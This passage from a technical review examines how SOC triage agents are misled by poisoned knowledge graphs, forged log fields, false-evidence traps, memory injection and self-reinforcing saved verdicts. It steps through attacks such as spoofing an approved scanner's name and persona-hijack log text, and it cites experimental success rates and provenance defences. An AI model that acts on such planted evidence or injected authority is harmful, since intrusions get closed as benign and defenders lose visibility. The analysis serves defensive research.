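These lower rates don't mean that the models detected the attack. Kereopa-Yorke and colleagues explain that the open question produced hedged analysis instead of a verdict, and they don't report how many of the hedged answers described the sanitiser as real. An answer that called the sanitiser a useful protection but recommended further testing might not be classed as "trusting", even though its reader would believe in a function that doesn't exist.

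The yes/no question errs in the other direction, toward "yes". The model may answer "yes" partly because it is following the question's instruction to consult the graph, and it had no second source that could support a "no". The 100% figure therefore applies to an agent that must give a verdict from one source.

Kereopa-Yorke and colleagues call such directed questions the most common kind in agents' work, but they give no data for this. The claim is plausible for the last step of a SOC investigation, because both the Google and the Microsoft agent in Section 1 must classify an alert as a true or false positive. The questions in earlier steps are more open, and the agent may raise a doubt then that disappears when it has to choose a label. To measure its own exposure, a SOC would have to test the whole sequence of steps with its own prompts.

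The study also had no human baseline, so its trust rates can't show that agents are easier to mislead than the analysts whose work they take over. An analyst who saw the same call chain, with proper names and a reference to OWASP guidance, might accept it as well. In a test by Ranade and colleagues, professionals without outside sources accepted most of the fake reports.

### How convincing the record must be

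The researchers also varied the quality of the forgery. Using data from a tool, they ran 20 trials per model at three of the levels and 30 at the competent level.

| Attacker's skill | The false record | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | GPT-5-mini | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | A name that suggests hacking | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Basic | A reasonable name, but a detail such as the file extension is wrong | 32% | 30% | 15% |
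| Competent | Correct naming and a reference to OWASP guidance | 100% (80% on the strict count) | 100% | 100% |
| Expert | Supposed code reviews, penetration tests and audits as well | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The models examined the records, and they rejected a suspicious name every time and a clumsy detail in most trials. But an attacker can reach the competent level with little effort by learning the naming conventions from the graph itself. It may take even less effort in an asset graph, because a false edge to the existing "approved scanner" node reuses a label that the company wrote and adds no odd name for the model to notice.

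Supporting records mattered when the researchers pasted the data into the prompt. Gemini 2.5 Pro never accepted the claim when the sanitiser appeared alone. Its trust rate rose to 53% when two more nodes recorded a code review and a penetration test, and to 80% with five nodes. Kereopa-Yorke and colleagues estimate that each objective takes a minimum of one or two changes. Their result with one altered node supports that estimate, but their scenarios with added nodes used at least three.

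The models were much harder to mislead when the content was visibly bad. In the insecure-examples scenario, the planted functions skipped certificate checks, contained passwords or built database commands from raw input, and three models rarely accepted them as patterns to copy. Kereopa-Yorke and colleagues point out that the models judged the content, not its origin. This does little to protect against a false owner or address, which looks no worse than a true one.

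### Data in the prompt and data from a tool

Pasting the graph's data into the prompt is simpler than testing an agent with tools, but it can give a different result. GPT-5.1 accepted the false claim in none of 30 trials with pasted text and in all 30 when a tool returned the data, so a company that had tested it only with pasted text would have judged it safe. GPT-4o accepted the claim every time in both tests, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 accepted it in 97% of trials with pasted text and 100% with a tool.

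Other results from Kereopa-Yorke and colleagues cast doubt on their claim that the form of delivery alone caused GPT-5.1's reversal. In some tests, the names of the false functions began with a prefix that marked them as security-test data, so that the researchers could find and delete them. When the claim was delivered as pasted text, GPT-5.1 accepted it in all 20 trials with the prefix and in none without it, so changing the names was enough to change the result.

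The researchers describe the prefix as a minor cue for scepticism, but no model trusted the data less when the prefix was there, and Claude Opus 4.6 went from 0% without it to 100% with it. Perhaps the word "security" in the prefix made the functions seem more authoritative. The pasted and tool versions also differed in prompt wording and data format, so several things changed at once.

A further experiment separated some of these features for Claude Sonnet 4.6. The researchers varied whether the data came in a tool result or a user's message, whether it was in JSON (a common format for structured data) or plain text, whether its structure was described, and whether the system prompt was general or agent-specific. They ran ten trials of each of the 16 combinations. The trust rate was 100% in all eight combinations with a user's message and all four with JSON from a tool. In the four with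 plain text from a tool, it ranged from 40% to 100% and averaged 75%.

For this model, tool delivery lowered trust in one format and made no difference in the other. Kereopa-Yorke and colleagues attribute 62.9% of the variation to the interaction between tool delivery and JSON, but the figure calculated from their 16 results is 15.7%. Their advice to test an agent with the tools it will use still holds. The evidence doesn't support a general rule that models accept information from tools more readily than from text.

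### From source code to machines and accounts

All of these tests concern source code. Kereopa-Yorke and colleagues also studied the public documentation of four other code-analysis products and judged that one, Sourcegraph with its assistant Cody, met all five conditions. They think an attacker could store a false note in another, Semgrep, saying that a certain check produces false positives, which would lead the assistant to dismiss real flaws. They did not attack any of these products, and they leave tests on other kinds of graphs to future work, so any figure for an asset or identity graph is an inference.

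The false-package scenario best supports that inference. Which package is current and which address belongs to the approved scanner are both arbitrary facts that the organisation decides, and nothing in either record looks dangerous. All nine models accepted the false package in every trial. The rerouted monitoring is even closer to a SOC's work, but it was a demonstration without repeated trials.

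A model's general knowledge is also less useful here. Its training data may contradict a report's claim about how a piece of malware behaves, but it can't show who uses 10.20.4.17.

Other differences favour the defender. A SOC agent can usually consult logs and several data stores. In a small test by Kereopa-Yorke and colleagues, trust fell to between 0% and 25% when a second source contradicted the graph. Regular imports may also overwrite an attacker's change, unless the merging rule keeps the most recent value and that value is the attacker's. The direct attack also requires write access, which a well-configured product may not give to the agent's tools.

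The results are therefore good evidence of how a model will treat a false asset record if the graph is its only source of information, but much weaker evidence of how often a complete SOC agent would act on one.

### Later models and related attacks

Newer models have replaced those in the main test, and the study appears to have no replication or published reply. The researchers also tried GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4-mini with pasted text, but both returned errors in every trial. The evidence on how results change between model versions comes from other attacks.

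*Poisoned Playbooks* (2026) planted a false write-up in a knowledge base used by AI agents that solve security challenges. Claude Opus 4.6 rejected some false claims that the older Opus 4 had adopted, which suggests that newer models can refute more claims through better knowledge or reasoning. Other claims remained hard even for newer models to challenge. False claims about a company's private facts are probably also hard to challenge, since better general knowledge wouldn't help a model refute them.

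Attack success may also depend on the agent framework, the software that passes messages between a model and its tools. Kereopa-Yorke and colleagues used only one framework and leave others to future work. *Evaluating Authorization and Trust Boundaries in Agentic Orchestration Frameworks* (2026) compares several, but it tests false information in an agent's memory rather than in a graph. When the false information came from the current session, the attack success rate ranged from 66.9% with OpenClaw to 92.8% with AutoGen. For memory that lasts across sessions, it ranged only from 45.1% to 49.3%. A rate measured in one framework therefore may not hold in another.

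An attacker without write access may be able to imitate a trusted record. *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (Jeong and Xing, 2026) describes attacks that disguise untrusted text as data an agent relies on, such as a resource identifier, a statement of origin or the format of a tool's response. The attacks were effective against both standalone models and working agents. In a SOC, a log message could contain text that resembles an inventory record. The inventory itself would be correct, but the agent might read the imitation as evidence.

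### How OWASP and MITRE classify the attack

Researchers disagree on what to call attacks that use false data. Jeong and Xing classify their attack as a kind of indirect prompt injection, although it contains no instruction, while Kereopa-Yorke and colleagues don't count theirs as prompt injection because it lacks one. The label can affect which controls a SOC buys, since a product that stops prompt injection may search only for instructions.

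In OWASP's (2025) list of the ten most critical risks for AI agents, the entry closest to graph poisoning is ASI06, Memory & Context Poisoning. *Memory and context poisoning*, a training page by the security vendor Snyk, describes this risk as the corruption of information that an agent stores, retrieves or reuses across tasks. A false edge in the graph fits this description because the agent retrieves it and it persists until someone removes it. However, Snyk's examples are memory entries, retrieved documents and messages from other agents, so a database that the agent only queries is a borderline case.

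OWASP's *Memory Is a Feature. It Is Also an Attack Surface*, by a co-lead of the entry, emphasises persistence. In its main example, an attack on the coding agent Claude Code, a routine software installation placed malicious content in the agent's lasting memory, where it could influence later sessions and other projects. Anthropic then removed user memories from the system prompt. Unlike the scanner edge, the attack relied on planted instructions, but both the instructions and the edge remain after the event that introduced them.

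MITRE's ATLAS, a catalogue of attacks on AI systems modelled on ATT&CK, has a closer match in AI Agent Tool Data Poisoning (AML.T0099). Zenity, a security company that contributed to the catalogue, lists this entry among the additions in the first update of 2026. Kereopa-Yorke and colleagues later wrote that ATLAS covers the poisoning of training data but not of data stores that agents query at runtime, and they recommended a new entry, though AML.T0099 already largely fits.

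In MITRE's *AI Agent Tool Data Poisoning*, an attacker places malicious content where an agent's tool can retrieve it, and may target common queries. The content may be false information, instructions or both. A planted scanner edge fits this definition well. A changed field in a genuine record fits slightly less closely, because MITRE's example is a planted document. Kereopa-Yorke and colleagues also cite an older ATT&CK entry, Stored Data Manipulation, for altered properties.

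Two other ATLAS entries have similar names but describe different attacks. In MITRE's *AI Agent Tool Poisoning*, the attacker alters the tool itself, for example its description, its parameters or where it sends its output. The graph tool in Oracle Poisoning works as designed and returns what the database holds, so inspecting the tool would reveal nothing wrong. MITRE's *AI Agent Context Poisoning* covers manipulating an agent's memory or conversation. It is closer to the scanner case once the agent has closed the alert and saved its verdict as a precedent, because the falsehood is then in the agent's own records as well as in the graph.

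## False evidence in logs and in agents' saved findings

An attacker can mislead a SOC agent through the text an intrusion leaves in the logs it reads, without publishing a report or writing to the graph. If the agent reaches a wrong verdict and saves it, that verdict can turn up as a past case in later investigations. Researchers have tested both steps, though mostly on small or older models and seldom on alert triage.

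### What the intruder writes

When someone requests a web page, the server typically logs the time, the address the request came from, the page requested and the name the visitor's software gives for itself. The server supplies the time, and the address is hard to forge once the two machines have completed a connection, but the visitor controls the other two fields. *Poisoning the Watchtower* (Pandey and Bhujang, 2026) lists web addresses, submitted form contents, domain names, email headers and attempted user names among the fields that an attacker can choose. An attempted user name needn't belong to a real account, since the log also records failed logins.

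An intruder who controls a machine can write more of what an agent reads there. They choose the names of the files and programs they leave, and they can replace a system tool so that it returns false output when an agent runs a command. This differs from ROAR, where the bait evidence is real behaviour.

### From a log field to an edge

Suppose the company's approved scanner identifies itself to servers as "corp-scanner". An intruder on the laptop at 10.20.4.17 sets a password-guessing program to send the same name. The name could then reach the agent as a fact in five steps:

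1. The build server logs the attempt, with the address 10.20.4.17 and the name "corp-scanner".
2. Collection software splits the log line into fields.
3. Graph-building software creates a node for the address and adds the edge (10.20.4.17, identified itself as, corp-scanner).
4. A merging rule or a language model treats the name as proof of identity and adds (10.20.4.17, belongs to, approved scanner).
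5. The agent asks who owns the address and retrieves the second edge.

The edge from the third step is true, because the program did send that name. The fourth step treats the visitor's claim about itself as fact. Software that merges records with a shared identifier could make this mistake automatically. In the prototype by Kurniawan and colleagues, a language-model tool builds the log graph, so the edges depend on how the model reads the log. Even if the software stops at the third step, the agent may draw the same false conclusion.

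The wording of the relation therefore matters. If the intruder types the scanner's account name and fails to log in, "attempted to log in as" describes the event correctly. A vaguer edge such as "associated with" suggests that the address normally uses that account.

Converting data to a graph may also remove some attacks. Software that keeps only names and relations would probably drop a long instruction hidden in a field, but it would keep a short false name.

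### Forged text in raw logs

Many assistants read the log fields directly. Pandey and Bhujang tested this with an attacker who can send traffic to a company's public services but has no credentials. They generated 200 artificial logs for each test condition, 120 of them malicious, and added forged text to one field of every malicious log. The model gpt-4o-mini then classified each log, summarised it or recommended a response. The forged text came in four classes:

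- A direct override tells the model to ignore its earlier instructions.
- A persona hijack imitates a SOC administrator who says that the entry is on an approved list and should count as benign.
- Context manipulation imitates the end of the log record and adds a forged benign verdict.
- An obfuscated payload makes an override look like encoded text.

The researchers tested each class against four defence modes. The naive mode puts the fields into the prompt without a warning. The structured mode marks where each field begins and ends and tells the model that the contents are untrusted. The sanitised mode adds a filter that replaces suspicious phrases. The constrained mode uses the structured prompt and limits the output to fixed labels or sentences.

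Obfuscated payloads never worked. Direct overrides never changed a classification and succeeded in at most 15% of cases on the other tasks. The other two classes did much better:

| Task and attack | Naive | Structured | Sanitised | Constrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classification, persona hijack | 68% | 15% | 22% | 33% |
| Classification, context manipulation | 17% | 17% | 22% | 16% |
| Summary, persona hijack | 49% | 44% | 35% | 24% |
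| Summary, context manipulation | 96% | 75% | 27% | 38% |
| Response, persona hijack | 34% | 11% | 21% | 20% |
| Response, context manipulation | 39% | 37% | 8% | 10% |

For classification, an attempt succeeded if the model called a malicious log benign. For summaries, it succeeded if the model accepted the forged claim, left out the attack or ended with an unjustified benign judgement. For responses, it succeeded if the model recommended no action or discouraged escalation. The obfuscated payloads serve as an accidental control, since the model missed none of those attacks, so the forged text must explain most of the failures in the table.

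Pandey and Bhujang report that the average attack success rate fell from 26.6% in the naive mode to 11.8% in the constrained mode. These averages include two attack classes that hardly worked, which an attacker would avoid. For the other two, persona hijacks and context manipulation, the average was about 50% in the naive mode and 24% in the constrained mode.

Contrary to the general trend, persona hijacks in classification succeeded more often in the constrained mode than in the structured mode, and the difference exceeded the study's margin of error of 7 to 9 percentage points. Pandey and Bhujang suggest that restricting the model's choices gave the forged authority more weight. Kereopa-Yorke and colleagues also found that models accepted a false record far more often when they had to answer yes or no. But the fixed labels in Pandey and Bhujang's study included "suspicious", a middle option,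 so their explanation is uncertain.

Summarization was the most vulnerable task overall because a summary can mislead without stating a wrong verdict. The researchers counted no explicit benign labels in summaries produced under context manipulation, although the attack succeeded 96% of the time in the naive mode. A monitor that searches for such labels would miss nearly all of these failures. The count may be slightly off, since the paper's example of a successful context manipulation is a summary that calls the entry benign.

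The study tested only gpt-4o-mini, a model from 2024, which couldn't search for other evidence. The researchers also built a simulated analyst from earlier findings on prompt injection. It predicted that direct overrides would succeed 92% of the time in naive classification, but the real model's rate was zero. Rates from gpt-4o-mini could be just as inaccurate for the models of late 2026.

The two successful classes also mix false facts with instructions. The supposed administrator claims that the entry is approved and asks for a benign label. The experiment can't show which part changed the model's answer.

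### False evidence without instructions

In *AgentLSD*, Golinelli, Drago and colleagues (2026) studied a wider problem they call adversarial task contamination, in which an attacker adds material to the agent's surroundings without changing the task or its correct answer. The material may be prompt injection or only false evidence, such as a fake test result.

The researchers used capture-the-flag challenges, in which a solver breaks into a deliberately vulnerable website to find a secret string called a flag. Six models first attempted 11 new challenges without traps and captured 41% of the flags. GPT-5 did best, with 32 captures in 55 attempts, followed by Gemma-4 31B with 28.

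Golinelli and colleagues placed one of 14 traps in the website's pages and did not warn the agent. They tested only four of the models this way, and the published results cover the five challenges that the models had solved most often. Because of cost, they gave GPT-5 only the five traps that had done the most damage to the other models.

The most consistent effect was extra work. Agents that still captured the flag typically needed 20 more turns (calls to the model) and 2,000 more reasoning tokens. Successful attempts without traps had mostly taken 10 to 30 turns, so a trap could easily double the number. The effect on success varied much more between models. Gemma captured almost as many flags as it had without traps, whereas GPT-OSS 120B captured roughly half to two-thirds fewer when it faced the most damaging kinds of trap. GPT-5 also captured fewer.

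The most damaging traps advertised a fake administration page or file, often with a suggestion to look there, which comes close to an instruction. The traps that Golinelli and colleagues call false validation, such as a wrong statement about what flags look like, are a better test of false evidence alone. They had a moderate effect on success but could add many turns. One false validation message added 39 turns to a challenge that Gemma had solved in about 10, although Gemma still solved it every time. On another challenge, a similar message cut DeepSeek-V4 Flash's captures from five out of five to two and added 42 turns. With five attempts per combination and dozens of combinations, some differences of this size could arise by chance.

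Agents could still succeed after requesting a decoy. The three self-hosted models requested one in 39 to 57% of the runs with traps. DeepSeek solved 87% of the runs in which it requested a decoy and 85% of those in which it didn't. For GPT-OSS, the figures were 28% and 65%, and it spent a median of 14 steps on decoys, compared with about four for the other two. Golinelli and colleagues conclude that robustness depends more on leaving a trap than on avoiding it. This is plausible, but an agent that is already struggling may also explore more decoys, so the decoys may not explain the whole difference between GPT-OSS's two solve rates. The researchers also didn't run a control with harmless added text.

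### From flags to alerts

Capture-the-flag tests show that false evidence can redirect an agent that is able to do the task. They are weaker evidence of how often a SOC agent would wrongly close an alert. In AgentLSD, a separate service tells the agent whether a submitted flag is correct, so an agent that believes a false result can discover the mistake and continue. A SOC agent that wrongly closes an alert receives no such correction, so false evidence that would waste effort in a challenge could lead to a wrong verdict in triage.

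Other differences favour the SOC. Its agent can often consult records that the intruder didn't write, and it doesn't have to explore every path that looks interesting. Golinelli and colleagues warn against applying their effect sizes to production systems. They suggest that a forged "resolved" event in a log could end an investigation early, but they didn't test this.

Agents can miss attacks during triage even when nobody has planted false evidence. In *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents*, Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues (2026) replayed four days of recorded network activity and gave agents 1,247 alerts, one at a time. The agents had to search the logs themselves before they dismissed or escalated an alert. They missed at least 40.4% of the 225 attack alerts with each of five common ways of organising their reasoning.

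Many of these mistakes followed an empty search. When an agent's searches returned no records, four of the five approaches dismissed at least 88% of the attack alerts. An intruder might exploit this by getting a false name into the alert. The agent could then search for activity under that name, find none, and take the lack of results as a sign that nothing happened.

Asking an agent to review its own decisions introduced more errors than it fixed. One such approach corrected 16 wrong decisions but made 79 correct ones wrong. Tsegai and colleagues attribute this to the agent reviewing its decisions in the same context as the investigation, where it often reinterpreted old evidence instead of finding more. Their system, which has separate agents challenge and judge each proposed decision, missed 3.1% of the attack alerts.

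The 40% figure needs care because 220 of the 225 attack alerts came from two detection rules for failed web requests, which the attacker's scanning had triggered. No benign alert in the sample came from either rule, so a script that escalated every alert from them would have caught 98% of the attack alerts with no false alarms. Some SOCs might also choose to close an alert about routine scanning, even if it is part of an attack. The finding about empty searches is therefore more informative for other SOCs than the overall miss rate.

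### How a verdict becomes a precedent

One saved verdict can lead to others. If an agent closes the first night's alert because of the name "corp-scanner" and saves the case, the next night's agent can rely on that case to close its own alert and save a second. If this continues for ten nights, the store will contain ten verdicts that agree.

Their agreement adds no evidence, because all ten depend on a name that the intruder chose, and the later agents may never have looked at the original log.

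The falsehood also gains authority as it goes from an unknown visitor's text to an agent's finding to the company's own precedent. Labeling the case as an internal record would be accurate, but it would hide that the crucial evidence came from outside the company.

Wrong benign verdicts are especially likely to survive because a closed alert may receive no further review, as Tsegai and colleagues point out. If the SOC saves both benign and malicious verdicts, the unreviewed mistakes in its store will mostly be attacks that agents called harmless. A verdict based on an outdated address spreads in the same way, even without an attacker.

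To undo the damage, someone would have to find every saved case that relied on the original error, which is difficult if each case records only its conclusion.

### The "Misattribution Gap"

Ahad, Hossain and colleagues (2026) tested a similar process, which they call the Trust Laundering Chain, with agents that write financial and medical reports. An attacker uploads a fake company policy to a shared store that doesn't record where documents come from. Agents retrieve the fake policy, treat it as real and include customer or patient identifiers in their reports, which the real rules forbid. Software then saves the reports to the same store, where later agents can retrieve them.

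The researchers followed 14 of their more effective planted documents over 20 sessions. By the fifth session, the share of outputs that complied with the real rules had fallen to 19% of its starting level, and it was at the same level in the twentieth. With no planted document, compliance rose slightly. But the planted document stayed in the store throughout, so we can't separate its influence from that of the saved reports.

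Three other cases are more directly relevant to saved findings. In these, one model kept including patient identifiers after the researchers removed the planted document, and they attribute this to medical terms in the saved outputs. The same model sometimes included such identifiers without any planted document, so these cases are only weak evidence that a falsehood can persist after its source is removed.

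Ahad and colleagues argue for a stronger claim, that investigators will blame the model for failures caused by poisoned memory, then retrain it and leave the poison in place. They call this the Misattribution Gap, which gives the paper its name. According to the abstract, the attribution system identified the model as the cause of all 64 failures they examined.

That figure comes from one of three automated methods. The second attributed 32 failures to the model and 32 to memory, and the third classified all 64 as ambiguous. Poisoned memory had caused every failure in the test, so a method that always attributes failures to the model would also have scored 64 out of 64. The test therefore can't show whether the first method ever distinguishes between the two causes.

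The reported p-value of 5.21 × 10⁻²² doesn't help. It matches the probability of 64 wrong answers in a row from a method that should be right 53.5% of the time:

(1 − 0.535)⁶⁴ ≈ 5 × 10⁻²²

But the 53.5% comes from a benchmark on identifying which agent in a group caused a failure, not whether the cause was memory or the model.

Ahad and colleagues also give a proof that no audit of the model can distinguish poisoned memory from a faulty model. The proof holds only if the auditor can't test the model apart from its memory and doesn't find the planted document suspicious. An auditor could run the model with an empty memory and see whether the violations stop. Their own detection method is similar. It removes stored entries one at a time and reruns the agents, and it found the planted document in 21 of 24 usable cases. In 59 of 65 cases, the model's recorded reasoning also cited the planted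 document as its authority, so an investigator reading it would have had a strong lead.

Other headline claims are weaker in the detailed results:

- The abstract says that four safety classifiers detected nothing. Two of them did detect nothing, but the other two flagged 20% and 30% of the entries when they checked the final output.
- The measured harm depends on who counts. A search for the forbidden identifiers in the text gives an attack success rate of 19.5%, and adding a language model's judgement raises it to 87.7%.
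- The origin of the planted document is "permanently lost" because the test store never recorded it. Ahad and colleagues describe this as the default in popular agent frameworks, so the weakness is common, but a developer can avoid it.

The models had between 7 and 20 billion parameters, which is small by 2026 standards, and none of the tests used security cases. The study supports the narrower point that an outsider's text can be mistaken for company policy when a store doesn't record where its contents came from. How often this would corrupt a SOC's case store remains untested.

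### Poisoning memory through ordinary questions

*Memory Injection Attacks on LLM Agents via Query-Only Interaction* (2025) showed that an attacker may be able to poison an agent's shared memory without uploading anything, by asking questions as any user can. In a hospital, for example, the attack, called MINJA, starts when the attacker asks about patient A and adds a note that A's records are now stored under patient B's number. The agent accepts the note, answers with B's data and saves the exchange as an example. The attacker repeats this with shorter and shorter notes until the saved examples look normal. When a doctor later asks about patient A, the agent retrieves these examples and may again use B's records.

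The original study reported that over 95% of attempts put malicious records into memory and that over 70% changed the later answer on most datasets. It described the attack as robust in realistic deployments. Sunil, Sinha and colleagues (2026) questioned that claim in *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents* because the memory in such tests starts almost empty. They repeated the attack with 50 versions of the note, first on an empty memory and then on one with six legitimate entries, two of them about the targeted patient.

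| Attack success | Empty store, three memories retrieved | Six legitimate entries, three retrieved | Six legitimate entries, ten retrieved |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 62% | 6 to 7% | 38% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 53% | 0% | 27% |

A few legitimate entries therefore made the attack far less effective, probably because the agent retrieved them instead of poisoned ones or because they gave the model correct examples to follow. Retrieving more memories made the attack somewhat more effective again. The last column may exaggerate this effect, because the store held only ten entries, six legitimate and four from the attack, and the agent may have retrieved all of them.

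The result comes from two small models and one pair of patients. It also depends on how the agent retrieves memories. Sunil and colleagues ranked them by how few characters differed between the stored question and the new one, which favoured honest entries that mentioned only patient A. A SOC agent that looks up past cases by address would retrieve every case with that address, poisoned or not.

Sunil and colleagues expect the attack to be even harder against systems with millions of records. For a SOC, the number of honest records about the machine or domain in question probably matters more than the size of the store. A build server may have hundreds of past cases that would contradict a false one, but an address that joined the network yesterday has none. A domain that the attacker has just registered has none either, so the empty store is the realistic test for both.

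The same study tested a filter that gives each new memory a trust score. With GPT-4o-mini, the filter rejected all 23 candidate entries. With Gemini 2.0 Flash, it accepted 82, of which 54 were malicious, and gave every one of them the highest possible score. A poisoned entry with that score has an advantage over honest entries with lower scores.

### Attempts outside the laboratory

Companies have already tried to plant content in assistants' memories. Microsoft (2026) described web pages with buttons that offer to summarise an article with AI. The button opens the visitor's assistant with a prepared prompt that asks for the summary and also tells the assistant to remember the company as a trusted source. In 60 days of reviewing links in email traffic, Microsoft found 50 distinct prompts like this from 31 companies in more than a dozen industries. Free tools make such buttons easy to add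 to a website.

All 31 were real businesses seeking publicity, not criminals. One was a security vendor that asked assistants, in its prompt, to remember it as an authority on security research. If an analyst's assistant stored that instruction, it might later favour the vendor's reports, even if no one had planted a false fact about a machine or an attacker.

Microsoft counted attempts but gave no success rate. It says the effect varied between assistants and over time, and that in several cases it could no longer reproduce behaviour others had reported. Ahad and colleagues misread this evidence when they describe 31 organisations that keep retraining their models while the poison remains. Those 31 organisations are the companies that wrote the prompts, and Microsoft did not report how many people or organisations the prompts affected.

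These attempts are evidence that outsiders will write to an assistant's memory when doing so is easy and profitable. Unlike attempts to poison a SOC, they target personal assistants and contain overt instructions. Pandey and Bhujang, Golinelli and colleagues, and Ahad and colleagues all staged their own attacks, and none describes an intruder who poisoned a working SOC's graph or case store.

The lack of reported cases is weak evidence that such attacks haven't happened. A successful attack would leave a closed alert with a reasonable explanation, which a SOC has little reason to reopen. Attackers have planted false evidence for human analysts before, as in the Olympic Destroyer case, and they have a similar reason to plant it for agents that read the same evidence.

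## Recording where data came from and labelling it for the agent

A planted edge and a true one can have the same wording but usually have different histories. For example, an import program may have written the true edge during a routine update, while an intruder typed the false one into a database session. Provenance is the record of where a piece of data came from, who or what changed it, and when. A source label is a shorter mark, such as "trusted" or "untrusted", that gives the data's origin or trust level to the agent or to a program that enforces rules. Both can expose data that entered the graph by an unusual route, but they help much less against false data that entered by the normal route.

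### What to record

The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C) published a general model for such records, called PROV, in 2013. In PROV, an entity is a piece of data, an activity is something that used or produced it, and an agent is the person, organisation or program responsible. The scanner edge is an entity, and the monthly import is the activity that generated it. The import used another entity, the inventory record, and the responsible agent is the import program's account. The inventory record can have its own PROV record, so an investigator can trace the edge back to the employee who entered the address.

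For the edge (10.20.4.17, belongs to, approved scanner), a full record might look like this:

| Item | Example | What an investigator can learn from it |
|---|---|---|
| Source | Inventory entry for the scanner | Whether the inventory still has that entry |
| Extraction step | September import, with the version of its merging rules | Which other edges the same faulty step produced |
| Author | The import program's account | Whether a person or an agent's session wrote the edge instead |
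| Time observed | 3 September | How old the fact is |
| Time changed in the graph | 5 September | Whether the edge appeared just before an intrusion |
| Supporting passage | The inventory row that names the address | Whether the software misread it |
| Signature | A value computed with the import program's secret key | Whether someone has altered the edge since |

Properties need provenance records as much as edges do. In the sixth Oracle Poisoning scenario, the attacker changed the safety fields of a genuine function. If the graph records only where the function came from, the false fields appear to come from the same legitimate source.

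The threat-intelligence format STIX has fields for some of this information. In MITRE's schema, "created" gives the time someone made the first version of an object, which differs from the time the fact became true. The "created_by_ref" field identifies the object's creator, "external_references" points to material outside STIX, and "revoked" marks an object that its creator has withdrawn. The "confidence" field is a number from 1 to 99 for how sure the creator is that the data is correct. A dishonest publisher can enter 99, so a SOC should treat this number as part of the claim and keep its own score separately. None of these fields is meant for an extraction step or a signature, so the builder of a graph has to store those elsewhere.

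STIX can mark single properties as well as whole objects. *Using Granular Markings*, published by OASIS, the standards body behind STIX, gives the example of a bank that puts different sharing restrictions on parts of a record about a fake email address. Those marks control who may see the data, not how far to trust it. Trust labels need the same level of detail because one record can combine data from different sources, as in a web server's log line, where the server supplies the time and the visitor chooses the name.

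Another useful field records the kind of claim. *Stored Is Not Supported* (2026) distinguishes between observations, attributed reports and hypotheses. A graph with this field could store the name "corp-scanner", found in a log, as an observation and the owner that software infers from the name as a hypothesis.

### From an answer back to the text

A stored source is of little use if it doesn't support the edge it is attached to. *Provenance-Enhanced Statements in Knowledge Graphs* (2026) points out that people can't check large graphs by hand, so software has to verify that the documented sources support the facts.

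*GraphRAGProv* (El Amrani and Galárraga, 2026) describes a system that makes this check possible for each answer. A language model extracts triples from a text and supplies a quotation for each subject, relation and object. An ordinary program then looks for each quotation in the text and stores its exact position. If it can't find a quotation, it asks the model to correct it. To answer a question, a model writes a query, and the database returns the answer with a formula showing which triples it used.

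On 400 questions from two public test sets, the system returned 327 answers and could trace 311 of them back to passages in the text. The model that built the graphs had access to the questions, the expected answers and the supporting evidence, so the rate on unseen questions could be lower.

A complete trace can still lead to a passage that the system misread. When asked which country a film's director came from, the system correctly answered India, but the trace led to the word "Indian", which described the film in that passage. When asked when a game's publisher closed, the system gave the right year from two true statements but never established that this company had published the game. Both answers were right by luck, and only someone who read the passages and the query could tell. When a query returns nothing, there is no trace to inspect. One query failed because the graph held the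 same man under two identifiers, a problem that also occurs in security graphs.

*A domain-specific knowledge graph for reasoning over AI security threats and defenses* (2026) describes a graph built from 780 research papers, in which software admits a triple only if a sentence quoted word for word from the source paper supports it. Its precision was 0.92 on 600 expert-checked triples, far above the 0.53 that Hakim and Song measured on threat reports, though the two studies used different texts and scoring rules. Its F1 score of 0.84 was only slightly better than the 0.83 of a structured prompting method. This rule removes triples that the model invented, but it would still admit every false statement in an attacker's blog post, because the post contains the supporting sentence.

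### What merging and summarising do to the record

If the inventory and a log both produce the scanner triple, software that stores the triple once with a single source field has to drop one of the sources. An investigator who later learns that the log entry was false can't tell whether the triple depended on it. GraphRAGProv avoids this by storing identical triples from different passages as separate occurrences, each with its own identifier and quotation, so deleting one leaves the other in place.

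A graph should also keep contradictory claims with their sources. When papers disagree about a defence, the AI security graph stores both "mitigates" and "bypasses", with the quotation for each. Google's merging rule instead uses the value with the latest start time. If the older value and its source are not kept elsewhere, the record of the conflict is lost, along with any evidence of tampering.

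Summaries are harder to trace because a language model writes new text from many edges at once. Software can log which edges it gave the model, but it can't observe which of them shaped a given sentence. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a survey of records of agents' work, therefore distinguishes between links that the surrounding software recorded, links that a model or a person inferred afterwards, and links that the agent declared, such as citations. The recorded links show what happened, while the other two kinds are judgements that may be wrong.

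A cautious rule is to give a summary the lowest trust level among its inputs. Under this rule, one anonymous blog post among 200 reports makes the whole summary untrusted, which is safe but may leave the SOC with hardly any trusted summaries. The same rule should apply to an agent's saved verdicts, because when their origin is lost, an outsider's text is treated as company precedent.

### Combining trust scores

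Suppose a path has three edges with trust scores of 0.95, 0.9 and 0.4. The software can score the path by its weakest edge or multiply the scores:

weakest edge: min(0.95, 0.9, 0.4) = 0.4

product: 0.95 × 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.342

As with the error rates in Section 2, the product only gives the chance that the whole path is right if the errors are independent. Otherwise the chance can be anywhere from 0.25 to 0.4, so the weakest-edge score is the most optimistic figure that fits the data. Its practical advantages are that it works with rough grades such as "high" and "low" and shows which edge most needs checking.

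Several sources for one claim should raise trust, but only if they are independent. If each of two sources has a 0.6 chance of establishing the claim, the chance that at least one does is

1 − (1 − 0.6)(1 − 0.6) = 0.84

If the second source copied the first, the figure stays at 0.6. An attacker can publish one false report and have ten blogs repeat it. Software that counts the blogs as independent gets 1 − 0.4¹⁰, or more than 0.999. The record must therefore include the original source of each report, which is often hard to identify for open threat intelligence.

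Paths can share an edge in the same way. Suppose two paths identify 10.20.4.17 as the scanner, and both depend on its host name, an edge with a score of 0.6. Each uses a different second edge with a score of 0.9, so each path scores 0.54. If the host name is false, both paths fail, so the correct combined score is 0.6 × (1 − 0.1²) ≈ 0.59. Treating the paths as independent would give 1 − 0.46² ≈ 0.79, which is too high.

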